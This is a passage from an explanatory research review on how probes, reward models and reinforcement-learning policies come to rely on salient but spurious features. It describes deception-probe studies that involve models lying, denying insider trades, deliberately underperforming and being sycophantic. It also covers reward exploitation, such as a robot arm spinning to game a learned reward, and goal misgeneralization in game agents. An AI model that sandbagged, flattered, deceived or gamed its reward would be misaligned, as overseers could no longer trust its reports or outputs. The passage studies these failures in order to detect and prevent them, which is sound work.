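This is better evidence for the role of salience than the original failures, because the researchers removed the prominent feature and the probes then found the intended one. But Laurito and colleagues found weaker distraction than Farquhar and colleagues had. Only a few CCS probes on Mistral-7B followed Alice's stated opinion, and the experiment with Alice's dislike of companies did not replicate on any of three models. The method also doesn't help when the wording of the prompt changes how the model represents truth. On a set of tricky factual claims, accuracy along the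 top principal component was 66% with a plain prompt and 79% with instructions to answer carefully, and clustering changed neither figure.

A later test suggests that more ordinary distractors cause similar problems. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems and added a distracting feature to one randomly chosen solution in each pair. When the feature was a character endorsing the solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

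The researchers suggest that endorsement is the most salient of the three features, but they infer this from the damage it did, which makes the explanation circular. Measuring each feature's variance first would have tested the explanation.

Another test used politicians' statements, each labelled for factual correctness and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about correctness, the answers from every method matched political leaning better than correctness, except for a group of methods that combined many principal components. One of the failing methods used labels, but only for an easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers. Labels help only if they rule out the salient alternative on the data where the probe will run. Salience may not be the only cause of the failures, because a small model may encode too little about politics to separate correct statements from incorrect ones.

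An intended feature may also not be salient enough to find at all. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a method that searches for labels that are mutually consistent according to a model. In one task, meant to be impossible, the "better" poem in each pair was the one that mentioned the sun, but the model was told only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing.

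### Models trained to give wrong answers

Truth probes need to work when a model's output is false, but on ordinary data the output usually matches the truth. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) separates the two by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it mentions Bob. For example, when the prompt mentions Bob, the models trained on addition accept a sum whose first digit is one too high.

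The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the true answer and the model's answer are perfectly confounded, and tested them on Bob's. This is close to the XOR puzzle because the name is constant in training and changes at test time. Probes in the middle layers mostly continued to track the truth.

The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true example above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They converted each score to a percentage of the gap between a probe that follows Bob's mistakes (0%) and one that reads the truth from Alice's prompts (100%). The best probe recovered 89% of this gap, and 75% when Bob's questions were also harder than those in training. What the probes followed again depended on the layer, and in later layers they sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth.

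Unsupervised probes did much worse when trained on more varied data. Trained only on Alice's easy questions, CCS and the principal component method each recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard ones. Training them on all the data, including Bob's prompts, lowered the figures to 15% and 36%. Varied wording had a similar effect on Mistral 7B. With ten or more prompt templates instead of one, CCS fell from 67% to about zero, while a probe trained with labels rose slightly, from 63% to 70%. More variety probably gives an unsupervised probe a larger number of prominent features to find, whereas labels keep a supervised probe from relying on them.

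### Recent tests of truth and deception probes

Probes may fail on new data because of faint directions, such as XORs, or because of prominent features that happened to correlate with the label. Yoo and Skapars (2026) provide evidence for the second explanation in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a deception probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other kinds of deception.

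| Test data | Probe from role-playing | Probe trained on the test task |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting on an insider trade | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Denying an insider trade | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Deliberately underperforming | 0.61 | 0.87 |

*AUROC. The last column uses the top 100 principal components of the role-playing data, with separate examples for training and testing.*

The last column shows that the information was available. The researchers then used some labels from the test data to search for components that would help a probe trained on role-playing transfer to each test. With 8 to 15 components on average, this probe scored 0.93 on the first task and 0.83 on the third.

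The original probe put most of its weight on high-variance components. The 15 it used most had a median variance rank of 8, while the components that transferred had a median rank between 46 and 71, depending on the task. A random choice from 100 components would have a median rank of about 50, so whether a component transferred was unrelated to its variance. A probe restricted to the components the original had weighted most heavily transferred about as badly as the original. In this case, high-variance directions spoiled generalization, and lower-variance ones could have restored it.

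The experiment used one model and one training set, which had only 231 examples after the researchers removed ambiguous ones. They also did not remove components while the model was running, so they can't say whether the model uses them. Still, the result is consistent with the contests between text features, in which lying had low strength.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) report a case that looks more like the XOR puzzle. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The probes transferred well among the five, but scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. One was sycophancy, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the researchers counted true statements as the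 lies.

In that second test, honesty is the XOR of truth and the instruction to be dishonest. A probe that followed only truth would score near 0, and one that followed only honesty would score near 1. The puzzle predicts a score near 0.5 when the two are about equally salient. But the instruction may instead change how the model represents truth, and the experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations. Either way, this XOR has a clear meaning, unlike the XOR of "Alice" and "not".

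A probe trained on every domain at once did well on all of them, so a shared direction existed even though training on one domain had not found it. Further training of the model can also change which probes transfer. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of statement scored 0.74 on sycophancy with the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model, but 0.62 with the chat version, which had been trained further to act as an assistant.

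Ying and colleagues could predict transfer almost perfectly by comparing the directions $w_A$ and $w_B$ of probes trained on two domains, using

$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

where Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. This explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the plain angle between the probes. The formula gives little weight to directions along which the activations barely vary, which supports the view that very faint directions seldom matter. However, it equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so a close link with accuracy is unsurprising. It also requires a probe already trained on the new domain, so nobody could use it to predict failures in advance.

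A probe's success depends largely on which spurious concepts its training data rule out. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier linear probes and mainly compares their training sets, because some sets separate the intended concept from spurious ones better than others. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on one arithmetic task scored 0.96 on simple facts, while a probe trained on another arithmetic task transferred weakly. Asking the model to judge whether each statement was correct improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. On harder tasks, transfer failed even with such instructions because the activations for true and false statements remained entangled. A faint feature or a prominent correlate does not explain that failure, and choosing a better direction would not help much.

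## Reward models: length, style and other easy correlates of quality

Training a reward model, unlike training a probe, usually changes the underlying language model. Developers start from a language model, replace its last layer so that it outputs a single number, and train it on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. Let $r(x, y)$ be the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $y^+$ and $y^-$ be the preferred and rejected answers. The standard loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons:

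$$\text{loss} = -\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}}$$

The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the marked preference. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, this probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13; if it scores 2 points lower, they are 12% and 2.13. Any property that helps predict which answer people chose reduces the loss, whether or not it is the reason for their choice.

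Many properties of an answer are easy correlates of its quality. Thorough answers tend to be long, organized ones often have lists, and people may like answers that agree with them. *DynaCF* (2026) lists markers of confidence and template-like phrases among the cues that reward models pick up.

The correlations can be strong, and they can be positive or negative. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated search for them in RewardBench 2, a set of human preferences for testing reward models. Among the safety questions, apologetic refusals predicted the label with perfect precision. In another part of the benchmark, the rejected answers were typically long and formatted. The search covered only the data, so it can't show whether any reward model relies on these cues.

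### Lists, jargon and length in controlled pairs

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined four reward models and the collection of about 80,000 preferences on which all four were trained. For each of five features, they had GPT-4o rewrite 100 answers to add the feature, then rewrite the results to remove it. Each pair consisted of these two rewrites, which keeps general side effects of rewriting from favouring one of them. Three people also judged each pair.

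In a sample of the training data, people chose the list in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer was a list. In the controlled pairs, the reward models scored the list higher 89.5% of the time. This looks like reliance beyond what the data justify, but it may not be. A reward model that could detect only lists would minimize its loss by giving them a fixed bonus of

$$\ln\frac{0.655}{0.345} = 0.64$$

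The reward model would then score the list higher in every controlled pair, but give only a 65.5% probability that people prefer the list. To find an excess, we would need to compare the size of the bonus with 0.64, but the study's main measure records only which answer scored higher. The people who judged the controlled pairs also chose lists about as often as the models did.

The justified bonus could also be smaller than 0.64. It would be zero if people chose lists only because those answers were more accurate and the model could detect accuracy. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes work that traces reliance to two properties of the data: an average tilt towards the spurious feature, and a correlation between that feature and real quality. Either can produce reliance even when the features are equally salient. One remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that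 differ in the spurious feature.

The models don't clearly favor jargon more than people did in the training data. People chose the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the relevant training pairs, and the models scored it higher in 47.5% of the controlled pairs. But people chose it in only 20.9% of the controlled pairs. The models seem not to have learned people's dislike of unnecessary jargon, which was obscured in the training data because jargon occurred alongside other features.

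The evidence for excess reliance is stronger for length. The reward models favoured the longer answer in 60.1% of controlled pairs, while people did so in 33.7%. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that length correlated with people's choices about as strongly in the training sample as in the controlled pairs, so the training data apparently did little to encourage a preference for length. However, the rewriting changed more than length. In the example they print, the longer answer about exercise also adds technical vocabulary and details about jogging and stress hormones.

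The reward models favoured sycophantic answers about as often as people did, roughly half the time. General-purpose models such as GPT-4o, when asked to pick the better answer, favoured them 75–85% of the time. The general-purpose models' training data are not public, so we can't tell how much of this preference the data would justify.

The researchers fine-tuned the reward models on 750 counterexamples, pairs in which the rejected answer had extra jargon, plus 250 ordinary pairs. This reduced how often the models favoured jargon by about 26 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13 to 39).

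Bharadwaj and colleagues did not measure any feature's salience before training, so their results are consistent with the claim that learners rely on the more salient features but do not test it. The reward-model results in the 37-feature comparison came closer to testing it, because separate contests had already ranked the features.

### Removing the correlation with length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) had earlier tried, in *A Long Way to Go*, to remove the correlation between length and preference from the training data. They trained reward models on three datasets: WebGPT (human judgements of long answers to questions), Stack (votes on technical answers) and RLCD (artificial preferences between chat replies). They then discarded pairs until, for any given difference in length, longer answers won as often as shorter ones.

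| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the original data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| The same after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| The same after balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |

A correlation of 0.72 is compatible with data in which the longer answer wins only 55.7% of the time, because the two numbers measure different things. A model that used only length would have a correlation near 1, however small its bonus for length. The high correlation shows that length outweighed everything else the model had learned. On WebGPT the model had learned little else, since it was only about 6 points more accurate than the rule "choose the longer answer", and balancing left it barely better than guessing.

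RLCD is more informative. After balancing, length no longer predicted the label, yet its correlation with reward was still 0.62. The reward model could be relying on length too much because length is salient, or longer replies may simply contain more useful content. The correlation can't separate these explanations because the researchers measured it on ordinary outputs, not on pairs that differed only in length.

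Singhal and colleagues also tracked the models' confidence in each training pair. Confidence stayed near zero for most pairs. When it was high, the model usually gave the longer answer the higher score, including in most of the pairs it ranked wrongly with high confidence. They conclude that length is an "easy" feature that dominates training, but this explanation is circular because they identified length as easy from the behaviour of the same models.

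Another intervention suggests that a reward model relies less on length when it has something else to learn. The researchers added training pairs that ranked a rejected answer to the right question above a good answer to a different question. The correlation between reward and length fell to between 0.35 and 0.43 on the three datasets, and accuracy did not drop.

### Robots that learn the wrong reward

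Reward models can also score movements. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied simulated robot arms with a known true reward. They recorded 324 runs by a skilled policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in, and used the true reward to label all 52,326 pairs of runs. They trained a small network to learn a reward from these labels, then trained a new policy on the learned reward.

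| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Policy's success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, the policy learned to fold the arm and spin it. The learned reward gave this behaviour an average score of 45, compared with 3 for the policy trained on the true reward, so the learned reward was at fault, not the policy's training. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of failure *reward confusion*.

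The reward model's inputs included joint angles and speeds, which had no effect on the true reward. Speed correlated slightly with reward in the training runs, and the learned reward rose slightly with speed. The policy exploited this by spinning very fast. The reward model may therefore have relied on speed hardly more than the data justified, and the damage came from extending this weak relationship to speeds outside the data. Removing the irrelevant inputs greatly improved the policy. It also slightly improved accuracy on new pairs, so the data did contain some evidence against using those inputs.

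The feeding robot instead failed because nearly all training runs approached the mouth from the front, where the distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position agree. The reward model relied on the signed difference, so the robot learned to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

The scratching task comes closest to testing salience. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since the last contact, and doesn't press too hard. The reward model's inputs contained all the information needed to detect a scratch, but more data, a larger network and perfect labels did not help. When the researchers added an input indicating whether a scratch had occurred, performance improved dramatically. This input only provided existing information in a more direct form, much like removing nonlinear layers in Hermann and colleagues' nesting experiments.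 However, the researchers measured the policy's performance, not the reward model's choices in conflict cases.

In HalfCheetah, a running task, the true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the inputs. With enough preferences, the learned reward roughly matched the true one. This also fits the claim, but the tasks differ in many other ways, and Tien and colleagues did not measure beforehand how easily a network could learn each feature.

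### Preferences inherited from the base model

Training two different language models on the same preferences gives a cleaner test, because the data can't explain any difference between the resulting reward models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues compared reward models built on Llama and Gemma. They used the models to score every word or word piece in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models based on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those based on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

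The base language models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave to these words. The researchers then trained their own reward models from both, with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed, and levelled off about a third of the way through training on 77,000 preferences. With a second dataset, training on about 100,000 preferences largely removed the gap. It remained large in an existing pair of models trained on more than 630,000 preferences, although their training method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities.

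This shows that a measurement taken before preference training can predict a reward model's leanings. But a word's probability doesn't measure how strongly a model represents a feature. The preference data may also contain little about what the greatest thing ever is. If so, the original leaning survived mainly because nothing in the data contradicted it.

Some researchers search a reward model's activations for the sources of its preferences. *SteerRM* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to find components that respond to format differences between paired answers, then suppresses those components when the reward model runs. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) also uses a sparse autoencoder, but to find components that shift when an answer is reworded without changing its meaning. Both methods analyse the reward model after it has been trained. Measuring the format components in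 the base model first, then checking whether the strongest ones came to determine the reward, would test more directly whether salience predicts reliance.

### Do reward models learn to follow instructions?

Developers want reward models that are trained on tasks people can judge to also work on harder tasks. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Generalization Analogies* with GENIES, a benchmark drawn from 69 pairs of training and test sets. They fine-tuned LLaMA-30B to choose the answer that better followed an instruction, then tested it on a different kind of instruction. They measured *elicitation*, the model's accuracy on the new test as a share of the accuracy it can achieve when trained on that kind of instruction.

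The model often generalized well. After training on Python problems, it judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy and 87% elicitation. After training on easy visual puzzles, it scored 75% on much harder ones.

In the reward model's training sets, following instructions had always gone together with being helpful, accurate and typical of text on the internet. Test cases that separated these qualities showed that the model had not simply learned to judge whether an answer follows instructions. It preferred disobedient answers when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying, correct answers when the instruction asked for a wrong one, and answers that repeated common misconceptions.

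Clymer and colleagues tested a simple rule that picks whichever of two answers has the lower perplexity, meaning the one more predictable to LLaMA before any fine-tuning. The rule's accuracy was the best predictor of the reward model's accuracy across the tests, with a correlation of 0.7. The reward model's choice matched the rule's on 70% of examples and the right answer on only 66%.

Perplexity could itself be a competing feature, because the rule "choose the more predictable answer" was 67–78% accurate on the training sets. If so, reward models should repeat the rule's mistakes more often when it is more accurate in training, but the correlation was only 0.2. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that features common in the pretraining data are more salient, though they describe their evidence as weak. They measured how predictable whole answers were, not how prominent competing features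 such as helpfulness and obedience were in the model.

A method based on the mean difference between good and bad answers also did better than ordinary fine-tuning on the benchmark's 15 tests. It improved elicitation by 12 percentage points over the perplexity rule, compared with 4 points for fine-tuning. It was less accurate than fine-tuning on data like its training set (86% against 94%), as we would expect from the comparison of noise-corrected and plain probes. It was also no better, or barely better, than guessing on 6 of the 15 tests.

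### Learning a task from flawed labels

In the experiments so far, the intended feature predicted the labels about as well as its competitors. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a case where it predicts them less well. They trained a small language model on a task, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. The rule "answer as the small model would" fits such labels perfectly, while the rule "answer correctly" is only as accurate as the small model. They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

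$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{accuracy with weak labels} - \text{accuracy of weak model}}{\text{accuracy with true labels} - \text{accuracy of weak model}}$$

Suppose a small model is 60% accurate, and a large model reaches 70% when trained on the small model's labels and 80% when trained on true labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then 50%. When a GPT-2-level model labelled data for GPT-4, the PGR was typically about 50% on language tasks. For reward models trained on ChatGPT preference data, it was about 10%.

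Burns and colleagues propose that a large model can recover the intended task if it already represents that task saliently. Recovery alone does not establish this. If the small model's mistakes are close to random, no simple rule reproduces them, and the correct rule may be the easiest one that fits most of the labels. In preliminary experiments, mistakes that were harder to imitate did lead to better recovery. Recovery may therefore depend on how easy the correct rule is to learn compared with a rule that reproduces the mistakes, as in Lovering and colleagues' work on extractability.

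The order of learning also fits this account. When the large model was much bigger than the small one, its accuracy on the reward-modelling task often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. The large model seems to have moved towards the correct rule first and learned the small model's mistakes later.

The researchers examined salience in three ways.

- They tested whether a few examples in a prompt were enough to elicit a task. For the largest models, this worked about as well as fine-tuning on many of the seven language tasks tested.
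- They trained linear probes on the final activations with true labels. These averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for fine-tuning with true labels. After the model had been fine-tuned on weak labels, the probes reached 78%.
- They tried to make the reward-modelling task more salient. The large model first learned to predict the text of the conversations and candidate answers, without seeing which answers people preferred. This raised the PGR by about 10–20 percentage points.

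None of these experiments tests whether salience predicts recovery. The prompting and probe results are averages over tasks, so they don't show whether the more salient tasks had better recovery. The rise from 72% to 78% appeared only after training on the weak labels, so it may be a result of generalization rather than its cause. The third experiment added extra text before that training, but the researchers did not measure whether this made the task more salient. The text may also have helped by exposing the model to answers written by people or stronger models. Burns and colleagues list a good definition of salience as an open problem.

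Later theory offers a quantity that researchers could measure in advance. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) considers each model's *principal representations*, roughly the high-variance directions of its activations. The large model copies a mistake only if the small model could not express the right answer through its own principal representations and the large model can express the resulting error through its own. If $P_w$ and $P_s$ keep the parts of a labelling that the weak and strong models can learn in this way, the copied mistakes depend on

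$$P_s(I - P_w)$$

where $I$ leaves a labelling unchanged. This brings the salience hypothesis close to variance explained, but applies it to the mistakes as well as to the intended task. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses labels that also contain a shortcut. In its theory, the large model learns fewer of the shortcut's features from the small one when the two models encode those features differently.

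Methods that rely on the intended task being salient can still fail when other features compete with it. Besides the maths and politics tests described earlier, Canavan and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge news-site comments for one property, such as toxicity, when another, such as sexual explicitness, was also present. Most methods did well when the prompt asked about toxicity and badly when toxicity was the distractor. They again inferred from these same results that toxicity was more salient, although they tested enough combinations that they could have used some to predict the others.

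## Policies: which goal or trait an agent takes from its training

A policy usually learns from its own attempts, whereas a reward model learns from answers that someone has already written. In *reinforcement learning*, the policy tries an action or writes a reply, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Because the policy learns from its own attempts, it is harder to test whether salience predicts which features it will rely on.

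An agent's training data change as its policy changes. For example, a policy that always turns right stops visiting the left side of a level and gets no more data from it. *SimBa* (2024) notes that this constant change makes it hard to compare the complexity of trained networks, so it measures the complexity of networks with random starting weights instead.

Reward also carries less information than a label, which gives the right answer for every example. Reward shows only how well the chosen action turned out, and in many games it stays at zero until the end.

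A policy's behaviour reveals its goal only where the candidate goals require different actions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term *goal-environment ambiguity* for cases where two goals produce the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere. Even outside training, a policy that misses the intended goal may be pursuing a different one, or it may just not be competent enough to reach the intended one.

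In *goal misgeneralization*, a policy competently pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this from failure without a goal by comparing how likely a path is for a policy with some goal and for a policy with none. In a small grid world, one policy walked to where the target had been during training, and they calculated a probability of over 99.9% that it was pursuing a goal. Another policy got stuck when its starting point moved, and the probability for it was 7%.

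### Code length and a policy that writes reviews

Cruz, Pona and colleagues tested whether extractability predicts reliance in policies, as Lovering and colleagues had found it does in supervised fine-tuning. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, they gave GPT-2 a short prefix followed by the opening of a film review and had it write 48 more tokens. A separate model scored how positive the text was. If the prompt had the intended feature, positive text earned a high reward; otherwise, negative text did. They trained the policy with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which makes well-rewarded outputs more likely but limits how much each update can change the policy.

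| Intended feature | Competing feature | Code length, intended | Code length, competing | Ratio of competing to intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Dash at the start | 907 | 171 | 0.19 |
| High rating out of 10 | The word "review" after the rating | 207 | 117 | 0.57 |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | The word "A" at the start | 174 | 113 | 0.65 |
| Dollar sign, after any hash sign | Hash sign | 127 | 169 | 1.33 |
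| Dollar sign, before any hash sign | Hash sign | 107 | 169 | 1.58 |
| Dash at the start | Even number of spaces near the start | 159 | 897 | 5.64 |

In the first experiment, every training prompt had both features or neither. The researchers then tested the policies on prompts with only one feature. Average reward on these prompts increased with the ratio in the last column, so policies relied more on the intended feature when it was relatively easy to extract.

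The code lengths came from classifiers that the researchers trained before any reinforcement learning, so the predictor and the outcome came from different kinds of training. This makes the result less circular than the supervised one. But a correlation across only six tasks depends heavily on the extremes, and the researchers designed the two extreme tasks so that one feature was practically impossible to extract.

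The policy also needed more counterexamples when the intended feature was harder to extract. To earn a high reward on prompts with only the competing feature, it needed none for the most extractable intended features, but needed them in 1% of the training data for "film" against "movie", 5% for the rating, and 50% for the number of spaces.

The 50% figure probably doesn't mean that the policy learned to count spaces. In that training set, half of the prompts had only the competing feature, a quarter had both features, and a quarter had neither. Negative text was therefore right for 75% of the prompts, and a policy that always wrote it would get every counterexample right. Such a policy would also lose reward on prompts with both features, and reward on those prompts did drop sharply.

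Training never included prompts with only the intended feature. The rating task was the only one in which more counterexamples clearly improved reward on these prompts. In the other tasks, the policy may have learned a separate response to each of the three kinds of prompt it had seen.

Cruz and colleagues discarded runs that failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither feature, because those policies had not learned the task. This is reasonable if developers would discard them too, but the results then cover only successful training. The filter also keeps policies that always write negative text. They found the same positive relationship in four tasks where the reward depended on toxicity and with a larger version of GPT-2, but for the larger model they used the smaller model's code lengths.

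They also trained a small transformer from scratch on the digit lists from the supervised experiments. It had to write an increasing sequence if the intended feature was present and a decreasing one otherwise. When the intended feature was as easy to extract as its competitor, the policy earned over 90% of the possible reward with 10% counterexamples. When the intended feature was whether the first and last digits matched, its ratio was 0.29, and the policy never earned a high reward on conflict cases with the same share of counterexamples.

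### How a policy can stop learning from exceptions

A policy can also follow a feature that is less predictive than the alternative. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included an answer supposedly suggested by another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was right. They varied how often the suggestion was right, with three training runs for each setting.

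| Suggestions that were right in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong suggestion |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

Some policies relied on a feature that was right only half of the time, although working out the answer would have been right every time. The model was able to learn to work out the answer, since it reached 99% accuracy in the runs without suggestions.

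The training method may make it hard for the policy to stop copying suggestions. The researchers used a form of *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which here samples eight answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Once a policy always copies the suggestion, all eight answers are the same and none scores above the average, so the policy learns nothing even from questions with wrong suggestions. In supervised training, each exception keeps producing an error, and such errors eventually made the slower feature dominant in the earlier linear example.

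The runs at each setting differed only in their random seed, which sets the random choices made in training. A salience score for each feature could therefore at best have predicted how often suggestions would win, not which runs they would win in.

Soubki and colleagues describe such side effects with the *Price equation* from evolutionary biology. Let *s* be how strongly a reply shows some trait, and let ω be the reply's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average of ω is 1, so the change in the average level of the trait is

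$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Suppose half of the replies are sycophantic, and an update makes each of them 10% more likely and each of the others 10% less likely. The covariance between whether a reply is sycophantic and its proportional change in probability is 0.05, so the share of sycophantic replies rises from 50% to 55%. This can happen even if sycophancy is not an explicit part of the reward.

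In the arithmetic experiment, the equation closely matched the measured changes. But it can't forecast them, because calculating ω requires the updated policy. In a second experiment, the researchers tracked 15 components of a two-billion-parameter model's activations during training on maths problems. Components that correlated positively with reward at the start generally became more active, and those that correlated negatively became less active. That initial correlation is close to a measure of predictivity, so this experiment doesn't test salience either.

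### Agents that run past the coin

The best-known example of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much less likely to ignore it.

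In a similar experiment, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and it still went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. The researchers then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though location had become an imperfect guide. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that CoinRun needed less variation, since placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level produced an agent that found coins anywhere.

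A third agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key led to a reward. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn substitute goals that use simpler features or are *denser*, meaning they give more frequent signs of progress. For example, an agent picks up a key before it can open a chest, and it can move right at almost any moment. Density may therefore be a form of salience that matters mainly for policies. But the researchers did not measure density or simplicity before training, so calling these goals easier is an explanation after the fact.

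Such a measurement might also give different results for different parts of the same agent. The agents had an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which predicts future reward. In CoinRun, the critic predicted the highest reward next to the wall at the end of the level, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there. Although both were trained on the same games, the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to associate the wall with reward. This may be because choosing actions only requires the direction of the reward, whereas predicting reward requires its distance.

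### Does colour beat shape?

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that the agent in that test saw a shrunken image in which lines vanished about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. The agent might therefore have chosen the gem because it was easier to see. Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze with equally visible objects and trained over 1,000 agents in it.

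In this maze, most of the first 100 agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the researchers used a green line instead, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem. The agents in each experiment differed only in their random seed.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to how the agents receive colour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow shows up in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find the yellow line using either one. An agent that uses only the green grid can't see a red line on a black background, so it goes to the yellow gem. If the line is green, it can see both objects and may choose the line because its shape is familiar. An agent that uses only the red grid can't see the green line, so it chooses the gem.

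To check this, they made agents choose between red and green lines on a black background. The agents split roughly evenly, and this choice explained 56% of the variation in their preference between the yellow gem and the red line. A few agents' behavior had no simple explanation. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly competent and also strongly preferred a white gem over a yellow line.

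A salience measure that compared "colour" with "shape" would have missed the features that mattered here. A measure that rated the red and green grids equally would have correctly predicted the even split, but not which grid each agent would use. Probing each untrained network separately might predict that better, because the seed determined the starting weights. But the seed also determined which mazes the agent trained on, so the starting weights alone may not determine which grid it uses.

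### A salience model of 298 agents

Salience did predict preferences in a larger set of maze experiments. For *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to reach objects with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in succession. The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, using 276 different pairs of objects.

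The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Chess-style ratings predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of the pairs not used to fit the ratings.

Brown and Young then modelled how training produces these preferences. In a simplified version of their model, each feature *i* has a salience $a_i$. If an agent starts with no preferences and trains on an object until that object has value *V*, each of the object's features gets the value

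$$v_i = V\,\frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

where the sum covers all features of the object. Suppose crosses have a salience of 2 and each colour has a salience of 1. After training on a red cross, the cross shape has 80% of the value and red has 20%, so the agent prefers a blue cross to a red ring. This is the same division by squared size as in the linear model.

If the same agent then trains on a black cross, the shape already supplies 80% of the required value. Training divides only the missing 20% between the two features, which leaves the shape with 96% and black with 4%. An agent trained only on black crosses would give black 20%. This is the blocking effect from animal learning. The real agents also showed it, valuing a new feature much less when it appeared alongside one they already valued.

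The full model also lets training on one feature change the value of another. The researchers fitted its 57 parameters to the agents' choices. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, the model still predicted the preferences of agents with two stages better than the alternatives the researchers tried. A version that ignored the order of the two stages did almost as well, so order had a real but fairly small effect.

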